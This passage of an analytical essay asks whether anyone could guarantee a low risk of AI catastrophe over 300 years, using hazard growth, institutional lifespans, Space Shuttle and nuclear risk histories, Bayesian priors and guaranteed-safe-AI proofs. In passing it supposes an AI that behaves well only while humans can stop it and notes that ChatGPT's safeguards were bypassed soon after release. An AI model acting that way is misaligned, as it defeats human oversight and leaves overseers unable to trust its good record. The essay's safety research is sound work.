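The total risk reaches its limit even sooner. If the hazard starts at $h$ and multiplies by $g$ every year, the sum of the hazards up to time $t$ is $h(g^t-1)/\ln g$. The target allows a sum of $300h$, which is what a constant hazard would use in 300 years. Setting the two equal gives the time at which the whole allowance is gone:

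$$t = \frac{\ln(1+300\ln g)}{\ln g}$$

| Yearly growth in capacity | Hazard after five years, compared with the start | Time until the 300-year allowance is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | 2,060 times | 4.0 years |
| 2.6-fold | 119 times | 5.9 years |
| 50% | 7.6 times | 12 years |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 36 years |

Epoch AI expects growth in capacity to slow from its rate of 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. But even growth of 10% a year would use up the allowance for three centuries in 36 years. When growth stops, the hazard stays at the level it has reached. Keeping the hazard constant during 4.6-fold annual growth would require the risk per action to fall by 78% every year.

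The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that the hazard is proportional to the number of actions. If the main danger is a flaw that all copies share and a single outside event would trigger, extra copies add little risk. Some of the new agents will also look for security holes or monitor other agents, which could lower the risk per action. Some evidence suggests that harm does not simply follow capability and use. Two polls reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from June and September 2026, detected no increase in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents, even though very capable models had come out in the meantime. However, three months is a short time, and ordinary cyber incidents may be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe.

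The hazard could also grow faster than the number of actions, because agents affect one another. With 2,000 times as many agents, about four million times as many pairs could interact. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents passed tasks down a chain of command. In some of these hierarchies, longer chains led to more actions that nobody had authorised, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. In other experiments, agents based on the same model tended to fail together.

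Nobody knows which of these effects is stronger, and a certificate like Levy and Perl's is not enough to determine this because it states only a failure rate per hour of operation. If the number of hours rises a thousandfold, the risk per year can rise a thousandfold too, even though the hourly rate stays as certified. To turn a certified rate into a bound for 300 years, someone has to predict how much people will use AI, and for what, throughout that period.

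### Institutions seldom last 300 years

Requiring a new test after each change avoids some of these problems, but only if someone competent keeps running the tests. The companies that would have to run them are also changing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Most of what outsiders know about a company's staff and methods can go out of date even if the company still exists under the same name.

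Over longer periods, even the developer's name is unlikely to last. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. A company's risk of disappearing was roughly the same at every age, and the typical half-life was about ten years. If that rate continued, a company's chance of lasting 300 years would be about one in a billion. Many of these companies disappeared through mergers and takeovers, so their safety practices could have survived under a new owner. But the new owner may have different incentives, which nobody could have examined when the guarantee was issued.

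Governments would have to make the companies keep their promises, and constitutions do not last very long either. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions since 1789 have lasted less than 20 years on average. A new constitution need not abolish a country's safety regulator, but a 300-year guarantee would probably have to survive many changes to the legal order that enforces it.

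States might also become more fragile as they age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis, the statistics of lifespans, to hundreds of premodern states. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. If each state's hazard were constant, a mixture of strong and weak states would show a falling risk, like the crate of light bulbs. The rising risk therefore suggests that individual states became more vulnerable as they aged.

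Premodern kingdoms are a poor model for a modern regulator, and some universities and churches have lasted much longer than 300 years. But a guarantee needs people to keep doing a particular job well, and an organisation can survive for decades while its attention to that job varies. In NASA's *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (2012), the American space agency's safety staff describe how their funding fluctuated a great deal over the Shuttle's 40-year history in response to accidents and periods of successful missions.

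If safety funding rises after accidents and falls again in quiet years, a clean record can itself make a system more dangerous. The rule of three treats each year without a failure purely as evidence about the hazard. It doesn't account for managers who see the same clean years and decide to spend less on safety. NASA's staff recommended regular checks on the safety organisation's health, covering its budget, staff turnover, close calls and how often people used the formal process for dissent.

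### The Space Shuttle, flight by flight

The Shuttle is also one of the few complex systems for which engineers have gone back and estimated how the risk changed over its whole life. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's risk model and the agency's 30 years of flight experience to calculate the risk of losing the vehicle and its crew at important points from the first flight onwards. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, repeats the figures that the newspaper Florida Today reported from this work. The risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which destroyed Challenger in January 1986. By 2011 it had fallen to 1 in 90.

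People at NASA had believed something very different when the flights began:

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers at the time | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Engineers at the time | about 1 in 100 | 22% |
| Later estimate for the first 25 flights | 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 94% |
| Later estimate for the Shuttle of 2011 | 1 in 90 | 24% |

The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out in Appendix F of the official report on the Challenger accident that, if the managers' figure for the risk of failure were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

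Before Challenger, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. Applied to that record, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 12% on the risk of loss per flight, so it would not have ruled out the risk that NASA later calculated. But the record would have misled anyone who used it to choose between that risk and the managers' figure. A run of 24 safe flights was almost certain if the managers were right, but had only a 7% chance if the later estimate is right. The record therefore favoured the managers' figure by about 14 to 1, although that figure was too low by a factor of 10,000.

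The later estimate also comes from a model, built by people who already knew how both lost Shuttles had failed. It implies that NASA should have expected 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, and there was one. That fits reasonably well, since the model gives a 25% chance of one loss or none. The true risk could have been somewhat lower than 1 in 10, but it can hardly have been near 1 in 100,000.

John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time." This is probably true of the exact number, but the engineers' estimate was a thousand times closer than the managers', and there had been warnings. A failed seal in a booster rocket destroyed Challenger. NASA's legacy report lists problems with sealing in hot gas in the boosters on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, and a record that counts only catastrophes would omit all of these problems.

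How the risk changed matters at least as much for a guarantee as how large it was. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after the losses of Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia had made those causes obvious. Engineers often expect a new system to become a little safer after every flight as they find and fix its faults, but the Shuttle did not follow this pattern. NASA became safer by surviving its disasters and learning from them, which a civilisation could not do after a catastrophe.

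A follow-up study, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), examines times when the Space Shuttle's risk increased. NASA knowingly accepted one increase when it disabled the ejection seats, but an upgrade to the main engines raised the risk unintentionally. Other increases came from managers giving up some safety margin for better performance, or from causes outside the programme. If a planned engine upgrade can accidentally make a system more dangerous, then confidence that each new AI model is no worse than the last needs good evidence.

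By July 2005, the Shuttle had lost two of 113 flights, or 1 in 57. This average hides how the risk changed, because it is far too low for the first flights and too high for the last ones.

### Could anyone stop the change?

If change defeats the guarantee, one answer is to prevent change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that this will become possible after the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that people could then use AGI to build an institution that pursues a fixed set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. If this is right, such an institution could give us a reason to think that the future will resemble the past, which no record of the past can provide.

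Their argument begins with the preservation of information. Past institutions had to pass on their aims through generations of people and written texts, and the meaning shifted on the way. An AI system is digital, so an institution could store an entire mind and ask it, centuries later, how the original goals apply to a new situation. Error correction would keep the stored copy intact. Suppose one bit of data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted each year. Its chance of corruption within 300 years is 26%. With three separate copies and a yearly check that corrects any copy that differs from the other two, an error survives only if two copies fail in the same year, so the 300-year chance falls to about 0.09%. With five copies, it is about three in a million. If the copies were kept far apart, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

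The institution has to act on its goals as well as store them. Finnveden and colleagues propose that AI systems do all the work on which its survival depends, so that it never has to rely on humans with other desires. These systems would have to learn about the world, and learning might change their goals. To prevent this, the institution could often reset them to a well-tested state. For important decisions, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgment. It could also take a majority vote among many copies with slightly different experiences. If some kinds of question still caused the systems to drift, it could keep those questions away from them, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy or technological progress.

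The last step is protection from outsiders. The institution would need overwhelming economic and military power, which it could have if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It would then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution.

Each step has a condition that nobody can meet today. AGI has to exist, developers must know how to give it the intended goals (a problem that Finnveden and colleagues say remains unsolved), and the world's powers have to agree. The risks of reaching that point also fall within the 300 years. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. They think it "more likely than not" that, over millions of years, an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift that it wanted to. That level of confidence is far below the 99% that the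 target requires.

A more basic objection is that error correction preserves faults in the original. If the stored goals contain a mistake, every copy contains it, and the yearly check will restore it in any copy that has accidentally lost it. Majority votes have the same limit. They remove random errors, and Finnveden and colleagues recommend them against drift that is effectively random. But the copies share one design, and Pan and colleagues report that agents based on the same model tend to fail together. Finnveden and colleagues also warn that a stable institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could be an existential risk.

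Freezing an AI system's design makes the probability of catastrophe easier to bound, because each replacement design could introduce a new hidden flaw. But it also removes the opportunity to find and fix flaws in the existing design. If NASA had frozen the Shuttle's design after its first flight, the risk would have stayed at 1 in 9 per flight.

The institution could instead lock in a way of making decisions. Finnveden and colleagues mention one such goal, that civilisation should always decide democratically. A permanent rule of that kind would leave people free to correct mistakes and to make new ones. The rule would be stable, but the AI systems built under it would keep changing, and the hazard would depend on those systems.

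## Why the result depends on a prior that cannot be checked

If AI systems and the people who build them keep changing, a guarantee has to depend on a belief about how they will change. In Bayesian statistics, that belief is part of the prior. People with different priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, so a questionable prior often does little lasting harm. But for a catastrophe over centuries, the evidence needed for agreement arrives very slowly or not at all.

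### How far evidence can move a belief

The slow case is the program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. As Littlewood and Strigini found, such a record supports an even chance of running for a million hours only for someone who more or less believed in that chance already. Bayes' rule, written for two competing hypotheses $A$ and $B$, explains why:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)}$$

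The data affect the odds only through the last ratio. Let $A$ be a program with an even chance of lasting a million hours. The clean test multiplies the odds in favour of $A$ over $B$ by about 1,000 if $B$ has an even chance of lasting 100 hours, by 2 if $B$ has an even chance of lasting 1,000 hours, and by 1.006 if $B$ has an even chance of lasting 100,000 hours. The test is therefore strong evidence against bad programs, but it barely changes the observer's prior odds between a good program and an excellent one.

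Littlewood and Strigini accept strong priors if they have a scientific foundation. One possible foundation is the track record of the method that developers used to build the program. Suppose that each use of the method is an independent trial, and that an observer starts with no opinion about how often it succeeds. After $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

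$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successful products, the calculated probability that the next one will succeed is 92%, and it takes 98 successes to reach 99%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even these figures optimistic, because a new product is seldom as similar to the old ones as the calculation assumes.

A prior about future changes in the hazard is even harder to check. In the earlier example, the turning world's hazard jumps to 1% a year after year $T$, but every record up to year $T$ is equally likely in the turning world and the steady world. The last ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore exactly 1, so an observer who gave the turning world a probability of 5% at the start still gives it 5% in year $T$, after any number of clean years.

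The guarantee then depends on the prior probability of the turning world. Suppose the total risk over the next 300 years is 0.5% in the steady world, half the allowance of 1%, and 95% in the turning world. The guarantee holds only if the probability of the turning world is below about 0.53%. Someone who starts at 0.1% can therefore issue the guarantee, while someone who starts at 5% can't, even though they have the same evidence.

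After year $T$, people can gather evidence about which world they are in, but only by living through the danger. A catastrophe would settle the question much faster than survival, but too late for anyone to use the answer. Ten years of survival lower the odds that they are in the turning world by about a tenth. Lowering those odds tenfold takes about 230 years, and a civilisation in the turning world has only a 10% chance of surviving that long.

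### A prior that never fades

The problem in the two-worlds example, where one hypothesis copies the other up to a chosen date, can affect even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no real computer could run. AIXI starts with a prior that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce, updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

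A prior of this kind does only limited harm in pure prediction. When Solomonoff induction, AIXI's predecessor, predicts a sequence of bits that some program generates, it makes only a finite number of mistakes, and a different prior changes that number by at most a constant. This guarantee is little help when a single mistake can be irreversible.

For an agent that acts, Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They choose any computable way of behaving, $\pi$, and any ordinary prior over environments, $\xi$. They then add an environment $\nu$ that looks exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ gives it zero reward for ever. The new prior mixes the two in the proportions

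$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

so $\nu$ has a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is 99% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. While the agent follows $\pi$, both environments predict the same observations, and the share of $\nu$ stays at 99% for ever. By deviating, the agent can expect a reward of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, on a scale from 0 to 1. It therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as $\pi$ promises more than $\varepsilon$, and it never finds out that the threat was empty.

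The behaviour can be very poor. In one example, $\pi$ predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. An agent with the matching dogmatic prior keeps following $\pi$, although guessing at random would do better.

Leike and Hutter report that attempts to define a natural prior have failed, though they regard this prior as unnatural and a critic could fairly say that nobody would choose it. Some beliefs about AI have the same structure without being contrived. One is that an AI behaves well for as long as people can stop it, and differently once they can't. If one observer gives this a probability of 1% and another gives it 30%, a century of good behaviour under human control will leave both probabilities unchanged.

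Exploration would separate the two hypotheses. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which regularly explores and approaches the best possible average performance whatever its prior. To do so, it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap, a part of the environment it cannot leave, because it then only has to do as well as the trap allows. Leike and Hutter note that the ordinary Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally without added exploration in one class of environments, called ergodic, where it can always return to any earlier situation, but an irreversible catastrophe makes such a return impossible.

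### Listening to the most pessimistic plausible theory

If nobody can check the prior, one option is to rely on it less. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that estimates the probability that each AI action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee can be sure it doesn't underestimate the danger if it adopts the highest estimate that any member gives, whereas a majority vote could overrule the member who is right.

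Real theories differ in plausibility, so Bengio and colleagues weight them by posterior probability. They first assume i.i.d. data, in which case the posterior concentrates on the true theory as observations accumulate, provided that the prior gave that theory some probability. The guardrail selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough observations, that theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true one. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, and Bengio and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption unrealistic.

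Without that assumption, the posterior may not converge on the true theory, but the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely to fall far below its prior. If $P(i^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior probability never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. The proof applies Ville's inequality to the inverse of this posterior probability, which is a supermartingale.

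The guardrail can use this to draw up a list of theories to consult. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps each theory that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If

$$\alpha < \delta\,P(i^*)$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays on the list at every step. The highest estimate of harm on the list is therefore never too low. This covers processes that change, because a theory can describe a hazard that jumps in year $T$.

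Suppose the prior gives the true theory a probability of one in a million, and the bound must hold with 99% probability. Then $\alpha$ has to be below $10^{-8}$. Even if one theory has half of the posterior probability, a list with this cut-off could contain up to about 70 million theories, and any one of them could block an action. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound that doesn't need a list, but it divides by $\delta P(i^*)$, which here means multiplying by 100 million. The result would often be far above 1, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

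The condition also contains the prior probability assigned to the true theory, which nobody knows because nobody knows which theory is true. A designer needs this number to choose $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ chosen for a prior of one in a million guarantees nothing if the prior is actually one in a billion. If the true theory is not among the candidates, no $\alpha$ gives a guarantee.

Harm may also go unrecorded. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the system records harm. While the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, so their relative odds stay the same, as in Leike and Hutter's construction. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories stay on the list, and the guardrail can refuse actions that might tamper with the records. If it used only the more probable theory, it might use the wrong one.

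Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm's average payout depended on a hidden string of ten bits. The agent knew the features of each arm and learned about the string from its winnings. If a single payout exceeded a set limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. Seeking high rewards therefore conflicted with safety, as seeking profit sometimes does. Each game lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

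With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail used only the leading theories, rarely blocked anything and often let the agent die. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At values in between, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged over all theories, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. Guardrails with a large $\alpha$ also usually underestimated the danger of the actions where accuracy mattered most, those with a true 50% chance of an explosion.

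This experiment was easier than reality. There were only 1,024 possible strings, all equally probable at the start, and the true one was certain to be among them, so the designers knew $P(i^*)$ exactly. The trade-off between deaths and reward still appeared.

The risk allowed at each step also adds up over all the steps. One guardrail in the experiment cheated by using the true probability of harm. When it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk, deaths were still common, because 25 steps at 10% each would kill the agent 93% of the time. The target of 1% over 300 years has to cover this total as well as $\delta$, the chance that the bound itself fails. If $\delta$ is 0.5%, that leaves 0.5% for the actions. One decision a day makes about 110,000 decisions, so each could carry a risk of at most one in 22 million. With the same prior of one in a million, the list would have to include theories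 with a share of only five in a billion, and an action would be allowed only if its risk was that low under every one of them. A theory like the turning world could keep blocking actions for centuries.

### Reporting the worst prior

Conservative Bayesian inference treats the prior similarly, reporting the worst result that an assessor's stated beliefs allow. Researchers developed it to handle safety claims that experts only partly trust.

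Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues discuss the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The reactor's main protection system ran on software and was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable. At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of the stricter figure, they could safely treat the weaker one as true.

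Bishop and colleagues worked out when that reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert has confidence $1-x$ that the probability of failure is at most $y$. In the worst prior that fits this belief, the probability of failure is exactly $y$ if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

$$x + y - xy$$

An expert who is 99% confident of a failure probability of one in 10,000 can therefore claim only about one in 100. To treat one in 1,000 as the true figure, the expert would have to be 99.91% confident of one in 10,000. Tests quickly improve the result. At Sizewell B, extensive tests after licensing supported one in 1,000 with high confidence. But as with the replacement software discussed earlier, no failure-free record can lower the worst case below $y$.

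The expert can escape this limit by giving some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. The expert's confidence that it has none then approaches certainty the longer it runs without failure. Bishop and colleagues think an expert might reasonably assign such a probability to a simple system, parts of which mathematicians have proved correct. Doing so is much harder to justify for a neural network that nobody fully understands.

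They also warn that the worst prior depends on the question. A prior that is cautious about the next demand may not be cautious about the next thousand, so an assessor can't simply compound the result over a long horizon. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for a run of future demands. In one example, an assessor wants a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 demands. Someone with a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally plausible, needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. Someone who commits only to the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges needs to see 46,861. The tenfold difference comes from how the first assessor spread belief within each range, which people seldom have evidence for.

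After a failure, the gap can become infinite. With the uniform prior, one failure roughly doubles the number of demands needed, to 9,229. In the conservative calculation, the worst prior puts all the assessor's belief in the lowest range on a failure probability of exactly zero, which a single failure rules out. The lowest failure probability still possible is then the upper edge of the second range. If that edge is above about one in 4,600, even an infinite run of successes cannot restore the required 99%.

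*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a more surprising case. A safety monitor in a driverless car can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. An assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions. A long record without errors raises the assessor's confidence that the monitor meets the required limit to 95%, and then the monitor makes one mistake.

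If the assessor has assumed only that the total error rate is above zero, no finite clean record will restore 95% confidence. The assessor's stated beliefs allow that a good monitor might never make this particular kind of mistake. Under the worst prior, the mistake therefore proves that the monitor is not good, and confidence drops to zero and stays there.

Salako and Muhammad then add the belief that each kind of error has a probability of at least one in a million billion, which makes a finite record enough. After a first clean run of about 900 billion decisions, it takes about 10 trillion more, a thousand times as many as an analysis that ignores the kind of error would require. Whether a finite record can ever be enough thus depends on whether a probability is zero or $10^{-15}$. At a rate of $10^{-15}$, a monitor would make one such error in a million billion decisions on average, so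 no feasible test could distinguish that rate from zero.

They also examined doubt about the i.i.d. assumption. If the assessor has any doubt, the worst-case confidence first rises as the clean record grows, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean run might mean that the monitor is excellent, or that conditions have stayed easy for a long time, and under the worst prior the second explanation eventually becomes more likely. A clean century of AI use could be explained in the same two ways.

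Salako and Muhammad agree that assessors need not hold such extreme priors. An assessor who finds the result absurd can add a further belief and defend it, as with the driverless car moving to City B. The guarantee still depends on the prior, but the method shows which belief it depends on. For a catastrophe, the calculation after a failure would apply only to lesser failures, such as a monitor missing a dangerous act that did no lasting damage.

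### Doubt about the argument itself

Every calculation so far assumes that its own reasoning is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), examined what happens when it might not be. They were writing about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and about physicists' arguments that its collisions could not destroy the Earth. If $A$ means that the safety argument is sound, then

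$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(A)\,P(\text{catastrophe} \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{not } A)$$

An argument that supports an extremely low risk controls only the first term. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply the same formula to engineering. Suppose an argument puts the yearly risk at one in 10 million, and people trust it 90%. If it is wrong, they think the risk could be as high as 1%. The total is then at most

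$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

The result is 10,000 times the risk in the original claim, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. Strengthening the claim from one in 10 million to one in a trillion would leave the result almost unchanged unless it also made the argument more trustworthy.

The same doubt affects every year, because if the argument is wrong, the 1% yearly risk applies throughout. With these numbers, the total risk over 300 years is about 9.5%. Meeting the 1% target would require nearly 99% trust in the argument. That is demanding but not absurd, and doubt alone doesn't rule out a guarantee. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion, and Bishop and colleagues observe that wrong safety claims usually don't seem to be very dangerously wrong.

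They recommend adding fallback arguments. Suppose that if the first argument fails, people have 90% trust in a second one, which limits the yearly risk to one in 10,000. The total risk then falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000. This works only if the second argument doesn't share the flaw that made the first fail. A record of safe operation also helps. Someone who is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands can claim a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand after 1,000 demands without an accident. For an AI catastrophe, each demand would be a year.

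Nuclear power is one of the few fields in which careful estimates of rare accidents can be compared with a long record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's commercial reactors had operated for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five had suffered core melts, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one core melt per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times the estimated rate.

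A tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting them as one accident lowers the rate to one accident in about 4,800 reactor-years, which is still about four times the estimate of one in 20,000. If that estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more separate accidents would have been about 4%. The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American plants and the reactor at Chernobyl had a very different design. But some lists also count partial meltdowns at early reactors, which would widen the gap between the estimate and the observed rate.

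This error is much smaller than that of the Space Shuttle's managers, whose figure was more than 1,000 times lower than the actual rate of losses. But an underestimate as large as the nuclear one would still turn a 1% guarantee into a risk of 4% to 7%. People could measure the nuclear error only because reactors had melted and the industry had survived to study them.

### How far a track record can discipline a prior

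A defender of long-range guarantees can reply that priors are not arbitrary. Some people's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. If forecasters have been well calibrated on questions that have already been resolved, their prior for AI deserves more weight than a guess.

Some evidence supports this reply, even for fairly long periods. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, examined forecasts that specialists and educated generalists made in 1988 and 1997. They estimated the probabilities that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists outperformed generalists on nuclear weapons, so expertise can have some value over decades, but they did no better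 on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise gave no advantage even in the short run.

Nuclear proliferation and border changes are unusually favourable topics for long-range forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose topics that change slowly, and there were many outcomes to score because many countries could acquire a weapon or redraw a border. Even so, the longest forecasts covered only 25 years, a twelfth of 300 years. No forecaster has a track record on AI catastrophes, and none could acquire one that included a catastrophe.

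Low probabilities are also hard to check even where outcomes are plentiful. Suppose a forecaster gives many events a probability of 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that such events happen no more than 1% of the time, we would need about 300 independent forecasts in which no event occurred. Good calibration at 10% or 30% is weak evidence about whether the forecaster's 0.1% should be 2%.

A track record can justify more trust in safety arguments. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, reaching the nearly 99% trust that the 1% target requires would take a record of about 94 similar arguments, all correct. Regulators could collect such a record for claims about the next year or the next product. Applying it to a claim about 300 years assumes that long-range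 arguments fail no more often than short-range ones, and confirming that even one 300-year claim had held would take 300 years.

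## What a mathematical proof of safety covers

A mathematical proof does not depend on a track record. Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and nobody has to keep rechecking the result. If someone could prove that an AI system is safe, the guarantee ought to hold for 300 years just as it would for one.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work started the research on tiling agents, argued that self-improving AI needs something like a mathematical proof of safety. Such a system might rewrite itself a huge number of times, and a mistake in one rewrite could carry over into every later version. If each rewrite had an independent chance of making the system unsafe, that chance would have to be below one in 100 billion to keep the total below 1% over a billion rewrites. No feasible test could show that the chance was that low. But if a computer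 checks every step, a proof with a billion steps is about as trustworthy as a proof with ten.

A proof can help even if people aren't certain of it. They might have a 0.5% doubt about the program that checks the proofs, or about whether the property they chose to prove keeps the system safe. Every rewrite relies on the same checker and property, so this doubt counts only once, however often the system rewrites itself. Proof can therefore greatly reduce the total risk by replacing a billion independent risks with one shared risk. But the property must also keep the system safe in a future world that the people who chose it never saw.

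### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme for giving AI systems proofs of this kind. A guarantee has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that, in the world model, the AI meets the specification. The proof can show that the probability of failure is below some limit instead of ruling failure out completely.

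Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't guarantee an AI system's safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Over a long period, the inputs are also likely to become less like those tested. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but even a rate of 0.4% per decade would give a bridge an 11% chance of collapsing over 300 years.

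Each part of the guarantee can be more or less rigorous. The world model, for example, can range from a trained neural network that nobody can inspect to a model that mathematicians have verified follows from the laws of physics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority but notes that such models remain hard to build. The specification is also difficult, because nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers every situation. Developers can use a measurable substitute, but a capable AI may find ways to satisfy it and still do harm.

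Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the world model. Suppose someone proves that the AI meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The real system then meets the specification for all $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a step is a year, the target of 1% over 300 years requires an $\varepsilon$ of at most 3.35 in 100,000, which is also the limit on the yearly hazard without any proof. If a step is a day, $\varepsilon$ can be at most one in 11 million. The formula is conservative, since most errors in a model would not lead to catastrophe, but anyone who relies on it has to show that the model's error rate is as low as the hazard would have to be without a proof.

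### A drone in a tunnel

A small example shows where the difficulty goes. A drone inspects a tunnel whose walls are 90 cm from the centre line on each side. Once a second, the drone moves back half of its distance from the centre, while air currents push it sideways. If $x_t$ is its position after $t$ seconds and $w_t$ is the push, then

$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_t + w_t$$

Suppose that the air never pushes the drone more than 40 cm in a second. Then a drone that starts within 80 cm of the centre stays within 80 cm for ever. The proof is that each second the distance halves to at most 40 cm and the air adds at most 40 cm, so a drone within 80 cm at one second is still within 80 cm at the next. The equation and the 40 cm limit are the world model, and the specification is that the drone never touches a wall.

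Now somebody installs a stronger fan, which pushes the drone 50 cm a second in one direction. Starting from the centre, the drone drifts to 50, 75 and 87.5 cm, and hits the wall during the fourth second. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this tunnel because it only covers pushes of up to 40 cm.

An engineer who expected a stronger fan could have built in a larger margin. If the drone corrected three quarters of its distance each second, pushes of 50 cm would never take it more than 67 cm from the centre. Margins help when a change is bigger than expected but of a kind the engineer thought of, so they wouldn't help if a maintenance crew left a ladder in the tunnel, which the model doesn't include.

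The 40 cm limit also needs evidence. If the only evidence is a record of the air currents, the rule of three applies to that record, and a one-year guarantee takes about 300 years of data, as it would without the proof.

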